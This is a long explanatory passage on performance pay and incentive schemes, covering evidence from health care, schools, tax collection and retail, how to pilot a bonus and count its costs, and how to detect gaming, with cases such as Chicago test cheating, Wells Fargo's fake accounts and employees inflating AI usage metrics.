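In 2014 the scheme stopped paying English practices for a group of indicators. Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, examined twelve of these indicators in 2,819 practices. Recorded performance fell on all twelve within a year but hardly changed on six indicators that practices were still paid for.

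The size of the fall varied. The share of patients with hypertension whose records showed advice about diet, exercise or smoking was 62 percentage points lower than earlier trends predicted, while thyroid testing was only 12 points lower. Laboratories send test results straight to a patient's record, but a doctor has to enter advice by hand. Some doctors may therefore have continued to give advice but stopped recording it, which would mean the scheme had partly been paying for record-keeping.

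An earlier study by Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues (2014) found that performance mostly held steady after the scheme dropped several indicators in 2006 and 2011. But practices still earned money for closely related care, so doctors had reasons to continue as before. Scotland abolished the scheme in 2016. Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023) found that performance there fell relative to England on 12 of 16 indicators after one year and on 10 after three years.

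### Hospitals and clinics

American hospital schemes have mostly offered much less money. In the Premier demonstration, which began in 2003, Medicare (the federal insurance programme for older people) paid a 2% bonus to the top tenth of participating hospitals for each condition and 1% to the next tenth. Lindenauer, Remus and colleagues (2007) found that after two years, participating hospitals had improved their care by 2.6–4.1 percentage points more than hospitals that only published their results. But Jha, Joynt and colleagues (2012) found that after six years, about 11.8% of patients died within 30 days both at 252 Premier hospitals and at 3,363 others.

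North-west England copied the scheme in 2008 with bonuses of up to 4%. Sutton, Nikolova and colleagues (2012) found that the death rate for the conditions covered by the bonuses fell by 1.3 percentage points over 18 months, relative to the rest of the country. The larger bonuses may have helped, but so may the regular meetings where the region's hospitals shared what they had learned. Kristensen, Meacock and colleagues (2014) followed the hospitals for longer and found that the advantage did not last.

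In poorer countries, performance pay usually comes with new money, equipment and supervision, so its own effect is hard to isolate. A Cochrane review by Diaconu, Falconer and colleagues (2021) covered 59 studies from low- and middle-income countries and found mixed results and mostly weak evidence.

One of the better tests took place in Rwanda, where the government gave comparison clinics the same amount of extra money without conditions. Basinga, Gertler and colleagues (2011) found that performance pay increased births in clinics by 23% but did not increase the share of women who completed four prenatal visits. A clinic earned $4.59 for a birth and 37 cents for a woman who completed the four visits. Staff also had more control over what happened once a woman was ready to give birth than over whether she kept returning for prenatal visits.

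### Tax collectors and bribes

Tax revenue is easy to measure, but the officials who collect it may take bribes to lower a taxpayer's bill. *Tax Farming Redux* (Khan, Khwaja and Olken, 2016) reports an experiment with the property-tax department of Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. For two years, randomly chosen teams of collectors could keep on average about 30% of what they collected above a benchmark based on past collections. Other versions also took account of taxpayers' satisfaction and the accuracy of assessments, or gave managers more discretion.

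Revenue was about 10% higher in areas with any of the performance pay schemes and about 14% higher where pay depended only on revenue. Taxpayers there were not noticeably less satisfied than under the broader schemes. But most property owners paid no more tax than before, and they reported higher bribes. The extra revenue came from a small number of properties that collectors began to tax at their true value.

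Suppose an owner owes 10,000 rupees, and a collector will record only 4,000 in return for a bribe of 2,000, enough to make up for the risk of getting caught. With a 30% bonus, his team loses 1,800 rupees if he leaves out 6,000 of tax, so he now wants at least 3,800. The owner still saves 2,200 by paying the bribe, and the government collects nothing extra. A more cautious collector who used to want 5,000 would now want 6,800. That is more than the 6,000 the owner would save in tax, so the owner pays the full amount.

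The same economists later rewarded tax inspectors without paying them more. In *Making Moves Matter* (2019), they let the inspectors with the best results choose their next posting first. Among 525 inspectors, this raised the annual growth of tax revenue by 30–41%. A government that already rotates staff regularly could try this at little cost, though some staff would still have to take the unpopular postings.

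Better pay may also improve or worsen the pool of applicants for public jobs. Leaver and colleagues cite a Mexican experiment in which higher salaries attracted people who were both more skilled and more motivated to serve. In Uganda, the prospect of higher earnings discouraged public-spirited people from applying for village health work. In Zambia, advertisements that stressed career prospects attracted more talented health workers who cared just as much about their communities.

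### What separates the successes from the failures

The table compares the school experiments, where researchers measured results in broadly similar ways. The amount of learning that a standard deviation represents varies by country, so small differences between the effects mean little.

| Scheme | Starting point | What earned the money | Size | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andhra Pradesh | 25% of teachers absent (national figure) | Each point of pupils' progress | About 3% of pay | +0.22 |
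| Indian village schools | 42% absent without the scheme | Each day attended, with photographs | 50 rupees a day | +0.17 |
| Rwanda | About 10% absent | Top fifth for learning, attendance and teaching | 15% of salary | +0.16 from effort |
| Kenya | About 20% absent | School's exam results | 21–43% of a month's pay | +0.14 on rewarded exams, about 0 on others |
| Nashville | Scores already rising | Reaching a set level of pupils' progress | $5,000–$15,000 | None overall |
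| New York | Low-performing schools | School's report-card score | $3,000 per staff member | None or slightly negative |

The size of the reward does not explain the pattern. Fryer calculates that bonuses in Nashville averaged 8% of salary across eligible teachers, far more than in Andhra Pradesh. But size seemed to matter within the Rwandan clinics, where staff responded to the service that paid well.

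Performance pay is more likely to work where teachers' effort starts low, because teachers who are often absent can improve without learning anything new. Low starting effort was not enough in Kenya, where teachers found they could win prizes more quickly through exam practice than by coming to work more often. Rwanda's teachers attended much more regularly to begin with and still improved, perhaps because the scheme paid directly for attendance and good teaching, and outsiders checked both.

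Clear rules are not enough either if people don't know how to improve their results. Nashville's formula was fairly simple, and each eligible teacher received a report showing how the researchers had calculated the result. The teachers could see what score they needed, but they could not learn from this how to teach maths better. By contrast, a village teacher with a camera knew how to earn another 50 rupees, and a British doctor knew which patients to call in for a blood-pressure check. Before offering a bonus, a school district could ask some of its teachers what they would do differently to earn it. If they cannot think of anything useful, the district would do better to spend the money on training or on hiring stronger teachers.

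## Piloting a scheme and counting its full cost

Asking staff how they would earn a bonus is a cheap first test, but their answers may be as wrong as the managers' forecasts were in Ghana. An organisation with several sites can learn more by trying the scheme at some of them and comparing those sites with the rest.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Many employers compare results before and after a scheme starts. *Anatomy of a Contract Change* (Jayaraman, Ray and de Véricourt, 2016) shows how misleading this can be. On an Indian tea plantation with about 2,000 pluckers, a new contract in September 2008 raised the basic daily wage by about 30%, removed a penalty for low output and slightly raised the amount workers had to pick to earn each piece rate. If anything, these changes weakened the incentive to pick more. Yet average output rose from 30 kilos a day in the last week of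 August to 55 in September, a gain of more than 80%.

Much of this would have happened anyway. Over the same weeks of 2007, output had risen from 25 kilos to 34, and the same percentage rise in 2008 would have taken it from 30 to 41. Output had also been unusually low in August 2008, which made September's increase look larger. After allowing for trends and the weather, Jayaraman and colleagues put the gain at 20–40%. They attribute about a quarter of it to closer supervision and much of the rest to goodwill after the pay rise. Output started to fall in the second month, and the gain had disappeared by the end of the fourth.

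Staff turnover can mislead an employer too, since a selection effect may look like extra effort. People may also work harder because they know they are being studied, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. In the German bakery experiment, the leaflets about the bonus did not mention the researchers. Management called the bonus a "pilot", a word it had used for many short-lived initiatives, so staff had little reason to work unusually hard during the trial in the hope of keeping it.

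A bonus also signals what an employer cares about, but a memo could do that for less money. At the German supermarket chain, Manthei, Sliwka and Vogelsang found in *Information, Incentives, and Attention* that sharing information about profits raised profits without a bonus, and that adding a bonus brought no significant further gain. Feedback can affect effort too. At an American distribution centre with individual performance pay, Awaysheh, Bonet and Ortega found in *Performance Feedback and Productivity* that employees worked harder when feedback suggested that extra effort would be worthwhile, and eased off when it suggested the opposite. A pilot should therefore give the comparison group the same information and feedback as the bonus group.

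### Setting up a fair comparison

The safest method is to choose the pilot sites at random. Friebel and colleagues predicted each bakery shop's sales from past records, ranked the shops by predicted sales, and tossed a coin within each adjacent pair to decide which shop would get the scheme. This gave them two groups with very similar sales. Randomising whole shops also avoids putting people who work side by side on different pay schemes.

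Alternatively, the employer can introduce the scheme everywhere but draw lots for the order. The sites still waiting serve as the comparison group. Staff may find this fairer, but to measure the effect after a year, the employer has to keep some sites waiting for a year. The bakery chain extended its bonus to every shop in July 2014, and over the next six months the gap between the two groups shrank from 3% to about 1%, too small to distinguish from zero. That is what one would expect if the bonus had caused the gap.

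Managers can undermine a pilot if it costs them money. The bakery's district managers had bonuses that depended partly on keeping wage costs down, so the company paid for the team bonus out of a separate budget. It also agreed with the works council to tell staff in the other shops, if they asked about the pilot, that every shop had had the same chance of being chosen, though only two employees asked.

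### How many shops the pilot needs

Suppose a chain hopes that a team bonus will raise sales by 3%. Some shops will grow faster than others even without a bonus, because of roadworks, new competitors or luck. Let s be the standard deviation of growth across shops, in percentage points, and n the number of shops in each group. The difference between the two groups' average growth then varies by chance with a standard deviation, known as the standard error, of

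s·√(2/n)

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen only 5% of the time if the bonus had no effect. To have a 90% chance of a significant result, the true gain, g, must be 3.24 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n = 21·s²/g²

| True gain in sales | Shops per group if s is 5.5 | Shops per group if s is 10 |
|---|---|---|
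| 1% | 636 | 2,100 |
| 2% | 159 | 525 |
| 3% | 71 | 234 |
| 5% | 26 | 84 |

If s is 5.5, the chain needs 71 shops in each group. Friebel and colleagues calculated from the bakery's records that they needed 70.

A pilot needs fewer shops if it compares each shop's sales with that shop's own past sales. Monthly sales in the bakery's shops had a standard deviation of about 40% of the average, mostly because some shops were much larger than others. Without past sales records, a pilot would need more than 3,700 shops in each group.

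If staff in neighbouring shops talk to each other, the chain may have to randomise whole districts. But shops in a district also share a manager and local conditions, so each shop adds less information. If each district has seven shops and differences between districts account for a fifth of the variation in growth, the chain would need 2.2 times as many shops, or 156 per group.

A chain with only 15 shops in each group would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true gain of 3%. The estimated gain would have to be nearly 4% to reach significance, so any success the chain announced would probably be exaggerated. The chain could run the pilot for longer, which averages out some of the random variation, or use it mainly to find practical problems.

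### Whether the bonus pays for itself

Suppose the chain has 160 shops, each selling $30,000 a month, and puts 80 of them on the bonus for three months. Sales rise by 3%, and the chain keeps half of the extra sales after paying for the goods.

| | Per shop per month | Whole pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on $900 of extra sales | $450 | $108,000 |
| Staff bonuses | −$125 | −$30,000 |
| Higher bonuses for managers already paid on sales | −$75 | −$18,000 |
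| Running the scheme | −$25 | −$6,000 |
| Setting it up | | −$24,000 |
| What is left | $225 | $30,000 |

The chain would make $432,000 a year by extending the bonus to all its shops. But many shops earn a bonus in a good month even if no one works harder. The German bakeries had reached their sales targets about 35% of the time before the team bonus. If the monthly costs stayed at $225 a shop, sales would have to rise by 1.5% to cover them.

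With 80 shops in each group, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points. An estimate of 3% is consistent with a true gain of 1.3% to 4.7%, which means anything from a loss of $30 per shop per month to a profit of $480. The pilot would have shown that the bonus raises sales, but not quite that it makes money. The chain could reasonably go ahead, since a profit is much more likely than a loss, and keep some shops off the bonus for another year to narrow the range.

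Published returns do not always include every cost. Friebel and colleagues report that each dollar spent on the bakery bonus brought in $2.10 of profit. That figure includes the cost of bonuses for staff and managers but not the cost of setting up the scheme. With set-up included, the return over the three months was about $1.50 per dollar.

The employer should also compare a bonus with other uses of the money. The bakery chain had redesigned 31 shops for at least €150,000 each. Sales at those shops rose by about 10%, far more than under the bonus, but the researchers estimated the return at less than 0.6% a year.

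A pilot can be expensive if the scheme does harm. The car company that lost sales when it tested prepaid bonuses had put 140 dealers on them, according to Olin Business School. An employer that suspects a scheme could backfire can start with fewer sites and decide in advance how large a loss would end the trial.

### What else to record

The rewarded measure will show only part of what happens, so the employer should collect the following from both groups, starting before the pilot.

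| Record | How to collect it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Inspect a random sample of work, including work that staff don't expect anyone to check | Faster but worse work |
| Quits | Note who leaves and how well they had been doing | Losing good people as well as weak ones |
| Hiring | Track who applies, who accepts and how they perform later | Better or worse recruits |
| Help for colleagues | Ask in an anonymous survey, and count hours spent training newcomers | People guarding their time or their methods |
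| Hours, injuries and sick leave | Use payroll and safety records | Output that comes from overwork |
| Later results | Keep measuring for a year, and after any bonus ends | Gains that fade, or the lasting harm seen among the German apprentices |

Friebel and colleagues found no change in unsold goods, quits or job satisfaction, and researchers posing as customers in 140 shops did not find the staff any friendlier or ruder.

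The employer should choose its main measure before the pilot starts. If the scheme has no effect and the employer tests six unrelated measures, there is about a one in four chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference.

### Depression and anxiety

Some costs fall on workers and may never appear in the employer's accounts. In *Pay-for-Performance and Employee Mental Health*, Dahl and Pierce (2020) linked a survey of 1,309 Danish firms to the medical prescriptions of 318,717 full-time employees. They compared 242 firms that adopted performance pay between 1996 and 2001 with firms that did not, and followed the employees until 2006.

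In a typical year, 5.2% of employees took medication for depression or anxiety. After a firm adopted performance pay, the share among its existing employees rose by 0.29 percentage points, or about three more people in every thousand. The increase grew each year after adoption. It was largest among employees over 50, at 0.77 points, and seemed to occur mainly among those whose wages had fallen.

The average may understate the harm to employees on performance pay. Only about 37% of employees in firms with performance pay were on it, and the researchers could not tell which ones. If only those employees were harmed, the rise among them was about 0.8 points. Prescriptions also miss people who are unwell but take no medication.

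Dahl and Pierce do not claim that performance pay caused the rise. Firms chose when to adopt it, and some may have been going through other upheavals that made people anxious. That is less likely because medication use had not been rising faster in these firms beforehand, and it did not clearly rise after firms adopted any of nine other practices, such as job rotation or teleworking. But even with this many employees, the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found. When a study with such a low chance of detecting an effect does find one, it tends to overestimate its size.

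### Injuries

The survey excluded piece rates, which have worried people for longer. *Performance pay and employee health* (Albæk, Jeppesen and Viinholt, 2022), a plan for a systematic review, notes that Adam Smith wrote about their effect on workers' health in 1776.

In European surveys from 2000 and 2005, workers on piece rates were 5 percentage points more likely to be injured than other workers, even after allowing for the hazards of their jobs (*Piece rates and workplace injury*, 2012). This is a large difference, because only 7.5% of the other workers reported injuries (ISHN, *Piece work increases work injury rate*). Profit-sharing and bonuses based on a manager's judgement did not show the same pattern.

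In *Performance Pay and Workplace Injury*, Artz and Heywood (2015) followed the same American workers over time. Injury risk rose substantially when manual workers moved to piece rates or bonuses, even among those who stayed with the same employer. The rise therefore can't be entirely because people who take risks prefer piece rates or because dangerous firms are more likely to offer them. But an employer that changes the pay may also change the work, which could itself affect injury risk.

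The formula for the number of shops also shows which of these harms a pilot could detect. A pilot that randomised individual workers would need about 750 in each group to detect a rise in injuries as large as the European one, and about 120,000 to detect the Danish rise in prescriptions. A company that finds no change in its employees' mental health has therefore learned very little about the scheme's effect on it, and should give more weight to the national data than to its own.

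### What published experiments leave out

Firms that agree to an experiment are not typical. The bakery chain approached the researchers after the discount supermarkets Aldi and Lidl had begun selling fresh bread. It already measured every shop's sales and set targets for them, and its chief executive supported the trial. A firm with poor records and reluctant managers might get a smaller gain from the same bonus, or none.

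Experiments are also short. The bakery and supermarket trials each lasted about three months, and the tea pluckers' burst of effort took longer than that to fade. Nobody can learn in three months whether a bonus leads engineers to neglect a product that will go on sale in five years. Researchers also prefer to study jobs with results they can count, so there is little experimental evidence on lawyers, designers or middle managers.

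Reizer argues that field experiments are not feasible for many such jobs, and instead uses records from Hungarian firms. Firms that paid bonuses to 10 percentage points more of their staff were 3–5% more productive, but bonuses may not be the cause, because well-run firms may both pay bonuses and do other things well. To get around this, he compared firms by how stable their revenue was, since firms with stable revenue pay more bonuses. If stability affects productivity only through bonuses, this comparison implies that giving bonuses to another 10% of staff raises a firm's productivity by 7–14%.

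The assumption is the method's weak point because an unpredictable order book could lower productivity by itself, for example by leaving people idle. Reizer found similar results among firms whose revenue hardly varied, which is somewhat reassuring. But the estimate is hard to believe. If the whole gain came from the extra 10% of staff, each of them would have to produce 70–140% more, whereas tree planters on piece rates produced about 20% more. Bonuses may also make colleagues more productive, but probably not by enough to explain the difference. The method can be used to study jobs that experiments cannot, but a manager should not use its results to forecast the gain from a bonus.

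## Detecting gaming and revising the scheme

A scheme can pass its pilot and still fail a year later, because people need time to find its weak points. The cause is often gaming, which means raising the measured result without raising the intended one. Gaming can be legal, as when salespeople delay an order so that it counts towards the next quarter's quota, or it can be fraud. It differs from distortion, in which people do real work on the rewarded part of a job and neglect the rest.

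An employer can look for gaming in five steps:

1. List every way to raise the measure without the intended result.
2. Search the records for the traces that each trick would leave.
3. Audit a sample with a measure that earns nobody a reward.
4. Change the scheme.
5. Search again, because people may have found a new trick.

The employer should list the ways people could game the scheme before it starts. It can anonymously ask a few of the people who do the job how they would collect the bonus if they did not care about the customer, since they know the tricks. Education Next's *To Catch a Cheat* gives such a list for school tests. A teacher can alter pupils' answer sheets, tell them the answers, or get the paper early and drill pupils on the actual questions. Altered sheets may show the same run of answers from many pupils. Drilling from an early copy would raise scores on that paper but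 not on another paper about the same material.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but the idea spread in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's shorter wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

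The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social statistics in 1976. He added that the pressure to corrupt a number grows with its use in decisions, so gaming should increase as more money or jobs depend on it. He also argued that this pressure damages the work itself. Suppose a hospital pays a bonus for treating emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and staff leave patients waiting in ambulances outside so that the clock starts later. The waiting-time figures are then wrong, as Goodhart would predict, but the ambulances are also unavailable for the next emergency, which is the kind of harm that concerned Campbell.

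Both laws have exceptions. In Andhra Pradesh, teachers' bonuses depended on maths and language scores, and pupils also did better in subjects that earned no bonus. A rewarded measure can become less reliable and still be useful, so an employer has to find out how much reliability it has lost.

### Answer sheets in Chicago

From 1996, Chicago's public school district made some pupils with low test scores repeat a year and put schools with poor results on probation. Teachers could lose their reputation or their job, though they had no bonus at stake. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for classrooms where teachers or administrators had cheated on pupils' tests.

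They looked for two signs of cheating. The first was a large rise in a class's scores followed by a small rise or a fall the next year, when the pupils had moved to another teacher. The second was an odd pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same block of answers, or pupils missing easy questions but getting the hardest ones right. Two pupils who guess at random on six questions with four options each have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of giving the same six answers. An excellent teacher might produce a large rise in scores, and pupils who have had the same lessons might make the same mistakes, but the two signs together are harder to explain without cheating.

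Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. Cheating rose sharply in response to fairly small changes in incentives, as Campbell would have expected. They warn particularly against "bright line" rules, under which a single point can decide whether a school or a pupil passes.

A statistical flag is still weak evidence against any one teacher. Suppose teachers cheat in 50 of 1,000 classrooms, and a method flags 40 of those classrooms plus 2% of the other 950, which is 19. About a third of the 59 flagged classrooms would then have honest teachers.

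Chicago dealt with this problem by testing pupils again. The head of the school system invited the economists Jacob and Levitt to try their method on new results, and 117 classrooms sat a second test, according to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*. Jacob and Levitt report in *Catching Cheating Teachers* that scores fell sharply in the classrooms they had suspected. Classrooms that had made large gains without suspicious answers kept their gains, and so did classrooms chosen at random.

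The last two groups made the audit convincing. If the city had retested only the suspected classes, their teachers could have blamed the drop in scores on pupils trying less hard on a test that didn't count. The audit also cleared teachers whose large gains were real, and an employer that treats every outstanding result as suspicious will need some way to do the same.

### Job trainees who waited to graduate

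In a 2004 paper, the economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke found a legal form of gaming in a large American training programme for poor and unemployed people. Local agencies earned extra funding if enough of their trainees had jobs on the day they formally left the programme. The agency chose that day, which could be up to 90 days after training ended.

An agency therefore had a reason to report people with jobs immediately and to keep unemployed people on its books in case they found work. At the end of the year, it faced another choice. Suppose the standard is 60%, and each of three agencies has reported 100 people and has ten unemployed trainees still to report.

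| Employed so far | Rate if the agency reports the ten now | What the agency gains by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 36% | Nothing, because it has already missed the standard |
| 62 of 100 | 56% | It keeps this year's award |
| 75 of 100 | 68% | Nothing, and the ten would count against next year |

The first and third agencies have an incentive to end their unemployed trainees' enrollment before the year is out, and the second to keep its own enrolled. Courty and Marschke found that agencies timed their reports to win awards. They also found signs that this timing used up resources and made the training less effective.

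The leaving dates showed that agencies were gaming the scheme, because unemployed trainees would not have left in such large numbers at the deadlines if leaving dates had depended only on when people finished training. The government later measured employment about three months after people left, so agencies gained less from choosing when they left. But agencies could still game the later measure by helping people into jobs that lasted just long enough to be counted.

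### Accounts that customers never opened

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, judged and paid branch staff largely by how many accounts, cards and other products they sold. In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, published an order describing what many staff had done to meet their sales goals. They opened accounts without asking customers and moved some of the customers' money in to make the accounts look active. They also requested cards customers had not asked for, and invented email addresses to enrol customers in online banking.

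The bank's own analysis found about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit-card accounts that customers might not have authorised. A wider review in 2017 raised the total of possibly unauthorised accounts to about 3.5 million. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal investigations, and admitted that senior managers of its branches had known as early as 2002 about the practices, which staff called "gaming".

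A 2017 report for the bank's independent directors shows that the bank missed a clear warning. In 2004 an internal investigator found that cases of sales gaming had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year, and recommended that the bank consider reducing or abolishing sales goals. The bank kept them. Executives were later reassured that it dismissed only about 1% of branch staff a year for sales gaming, but that figure counted only the people it had caught, so it could have reflected either honest staff or poor detection.

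The bank could have found the problem by phoning customers. If 2% of new accounts are false, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. The callers should not work for the branch or have a sales goal.

### Innocent explanations

Every one of these traces can also appear where nobody is gaming, so the employer needs a check that separates the two.

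| Trace | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Many results just above the level that earns a reward | People worked harder when the goal was close | Inspect the work that took them over the line |
| A rush before the deadline | The deadline made people finish real work | See whether results fall by as much just afterwards |
| A large gain that later disappears | One year's luck | Measure again, with a randomly chosen comparison group |
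| New accounts that nobody uses | Customers changed their minds | Ask the customers |
| More activity but no more output | People are still learning | Set a date by which output should rise, and compare teams |

### Two hundred questions a month

Researchers usually have to infer gaming from results, but in *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) could read what people had done. They studied a Chinese medical-device company that built an AI assistant to search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. The company opened the assistant to its office, sales and research staff on 1 March 2025, but only 14.8% of them tried it in the first month.

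On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all of these staff, about 5,000 people, to send the assistant at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who fell short received a warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for repeated failures. By the end of June, 59.1% of staff had used the assistant at least once. Some of them might have tried it anyway as word spread, but the order applied to every branch at once, so there was no comparison group to show how many.

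The company wanted people to use the assistant in their work, and the query count was only a stand-in for that. Anyone listing ways to reach 200 would quickly think of sending the same question twice, chatting about the weekend, or making up questions on the last day of the month. The logs contained traces of all three:

- Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220.
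- Each working day in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, but each of the final days accounted for 7–8%.
- 31% of queries either repeated one that the same person had already sent that month or had nothing to do with work.

Gong and colleagues used an AI model to judge whether queries were related to work, and its judgements on 1,000 queries agreed closely with those of three people. The 31% figure still probably underestimates the gaming, because a salesperson could ask a sensible question about a product without wanting the answer. The method also counts only exact repeats, although some of those may have come from people hoping for a better answer.

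### What happened when the target fell

Branches complained that 200 queries took too much time, and in July headquarters cut the target to 100 without looking at the logs. It announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice, and some branches treated the memo as binding while others treated it as a suggestion. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July, eight later in the year, and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December.

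Because of this confusion, the researchers could compare branches that switched to the lower target with branches that kept the old one. Suppose one branch switches and goes from 100 queries a person in June to 65 in July, while another keeps the old target and goes from 100 to 94. The first branch would probably have lost 6 queries a person anyway, so the estimated effect of the lower target is a fall of 29. Gong and colleagues made this kind of comparison across all the branches and months, measuring each employee against their own earlier use.

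They found that the lower target reduced use by 28.7 queries per person a month, or 30% of the average. Repeated and off-task queries fell by 26.0 and other queries by 2.7, so about 90% of the lost use was worthless. A manager who saw only the totals would have thought the change was a serious setback.

The estimate for useful queries has a wide margin of error, from a loss of about 12 a month to a gain of about 6. A loss of 12 would matter, since employees in the branches that switched had averaged about 63 useful queries a month before July. However, the number of queries that scored full marks for relevance to the employee's job rose by 11.5 a month.

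Gaming continued after the target was halved from 200 to 100. The cluster at 200 moved to the new target, with 11% of active users stopping at exactly 100, and 18% of queries were still repeated or off-task. But 25% of users now exceeded the target by more than 10%, compared with 5% before.

Sales per person also rose by 7% after the switch. This is the most striking result but also the least certain, because the researchers had individual sales figures for just over 500 employees in only eight branches. A large hospital opening near one or two of those branches could affect many of the figures at once.

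Gong and colleagues dropped each of the eight branches in turn, and the estimate barely changed. It also passed a statistical test suited to small numbers of branches. Neither check accounts for branches choosing when to switch, and a manager who acts promptly on a memo may be better at other things too. However, sales in the two groups had followed similar trends before the change.

The time saved also doesn't easily explain the size of the gain. If a pointless query takes a minute, dropping 29 of them saves about half an hour a month, or 0.3% of a full-time job. The lower target may have helped in other ways, such as by sparing salespeople a rush at the end of the month, when they also had deals to close. A company in a similar position could reasonably expect a lower target to reduce wasted activity, but it should not count on higher sales.

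### Leaderboards for using AI

Technology companies prompted the same behaviour in 2026 without fines. Some ranked staff by their use of AI tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. People who ran up their token count to look productive called it "tokenmaxxing". Gergely, in *The Pulse*, reports that developers at Microsoft and Salesforce also wasted tokens on purpose because they treated usage figures as targets.

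An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which gave the 250 heaviest AI users titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that some left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. The top user's 281 billion tokens could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. Meta had told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation that year, so they had reason to think someone was watching their AI use.

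Amazon's leaderboard, Kirorank, scored employees on their use of the company's AI platform for developers. Some ran AI agents on pointless tasks to raise their rank. Amazon had told staff that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several said they worried that managers looked at it anyway, according to Fortune (2026). Staff can game a measure even if the employer never pays for it. They have to believe that they gain nothing by scoring well on an audit measure, and the safest audit measure is one they can't easily influence.

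Both companies closed their leaderboards, but neither gave gaming as its main reason at the time. The Claudeonomics page went down in April, two days after the press reported on it, with a message saying it had closed because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta said the employee had removed it voluntarily. Amazon closed Kirorank in May, announcing that the project had done its job of encouraging people to use AI. But according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026), several employees believed it was closed because it was easy to game and encouraged waste. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, did ask staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

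In September, Meta told engineers that it would not judge their impact by token counts or dashboards of AI use. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* that new review guidance dropped "usage of AI" as a criterion and allowed people to reach their goals with AI "or other means". Meta called this a clarification and said it had always assessed people by their contributions, though some employees disagreed.

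Amazon kept its metrics despite their flaws. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, an October memo to the company's software engineers, Terkowitz (2026) calls measures such as token use and the number of code changes "deeply flawed" and warns that treating them as targets could raise costs and complexity. But Terkowitz also argues that they still correlate well with the results that matter, and that engineers may use them "with care and judgement" when thinking about their careers.

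The memo asks managers to find out why the lightest users, around the 10th percentile, get so little from AI, and whether the heaviest, around the 90th, deliver correspondingly more. The second check is a sensible audit because it compares usage, which people can inflate, with the work they produce. The memo calls it "a finding, not a failing" when engineers find that AI doesn't help with their work, and asks them to explain why.

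The argument from correlation is weaker. Productive engineers may use more AI because they have more work to do, in which case pushing others to use more AI would not make them more productive. An AI agent can also produce unnecessary code changes as easily as it can consume tokens, so some of the measured output may be inflated. An engineer who reads that a metric is relevant to her career has a reason to raise it. Tilo (2026) points out in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* that the memo does not say whether the metrics count in reviews or promotions.

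Amazon has also adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks how many engineers regularly use AI to write useful code. This should be harder to inflate than a token count, because an agent left running overnight would not raise it unless the result was useful. But it still rewards engineers for using AI when they could have written equally good code without it.

### Choosing a revision

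When an audit finds gaming, the employer has to decide whether to blame the people or the scheme. If a few people in one office are responsible, discipline may be enough. When staff in many places independently find the same trick, as they did at Wells Fargo, any replacements will probably find it too.

Lowering the target works best where people have some real use for the activity but not enough to reach the required level. Someone with 80 real questions a month has to invent 120 to reach a target of 200, but only 20 to reach 100. Someone with 130 has to invent 70 to reach 200 and none to reach 100. But a low target may no longer push people to try something new. The Chinese company tested only two levels, so its experience can't show whether 50 would have been better than 100.

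A company can also make the reward less predictable. Suppose a call centre pays bonuses on calls answered, and agents have learned to earn an extra $90 a quarter by hanging up on difficult customers. The company could record three measures (calls answered, repeat calls and complaints) and pick one at random at the end of the quarter to set the bonus. Hanging up would then earn an extra $30 on average, and less if it made the other two measures worse. An agent whose better work improved all three measures by the same amount would still earn the full $90.

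In a 2018 paper on schemes of this kind, Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer showed that uncertainty about what an employer will reward can make people divide their effort more evenly, but also exposes them to more risk. Agents may also feel cheated if they did well on the two measures that were not drawn. Keeping all the measures secret is worse in most workplaces, because secrets leak, and people who can't tell what earns the bonus may not respond at all, as may have happened in New York's schools.

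Random audits let an employer keep the rules clear. They cost money, but the employer needs to check only a small share of the work if staff know that any of it could be audited. The auditor should examine the intended result, for example by asking a customer whether a repair lasted, instead of checking that the paperwork is complete. Wells Fargo's staff could make an account look active by moving money into it, so a check for a positive balance would have missed many of the fake accounts.

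Dropping the incentive makes sense when the real gain is smaller than the cost. Suppose a bonus costs $20,000 a month and appears to bring in $50,000 of extra profit, but auditors find that 70% of the increase is false. The real gain is $15,000, so the employer loses $5,000 a month. If audits costing $3,000 a month cut the false share to 50%, the real gain would be $25,000 and the employer would make $2,000 a month. This calculation assumes gaming does no harm beyond the wasted bonus. Where it hurts customers, as it did at the bank, a small profit would not justify keeping the scheme.

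Wells Fargo ended its product sales goals in October 2016, and customers opened 44% fewer current accounts that month than a year earlier. Some of the missing accounts would have been false, but the scandal was also front-page news, and many people must have taken their business elsewhere. The two causes can't be separated using the monthly total alone. An employer that drops an incentive without a scandal should keep its audit measure running for at least a few months, or it will not know whether a fall in the rewarded number matters. The same uncertainty arose when British doctors were no longer paid for recording lifestyle advice.

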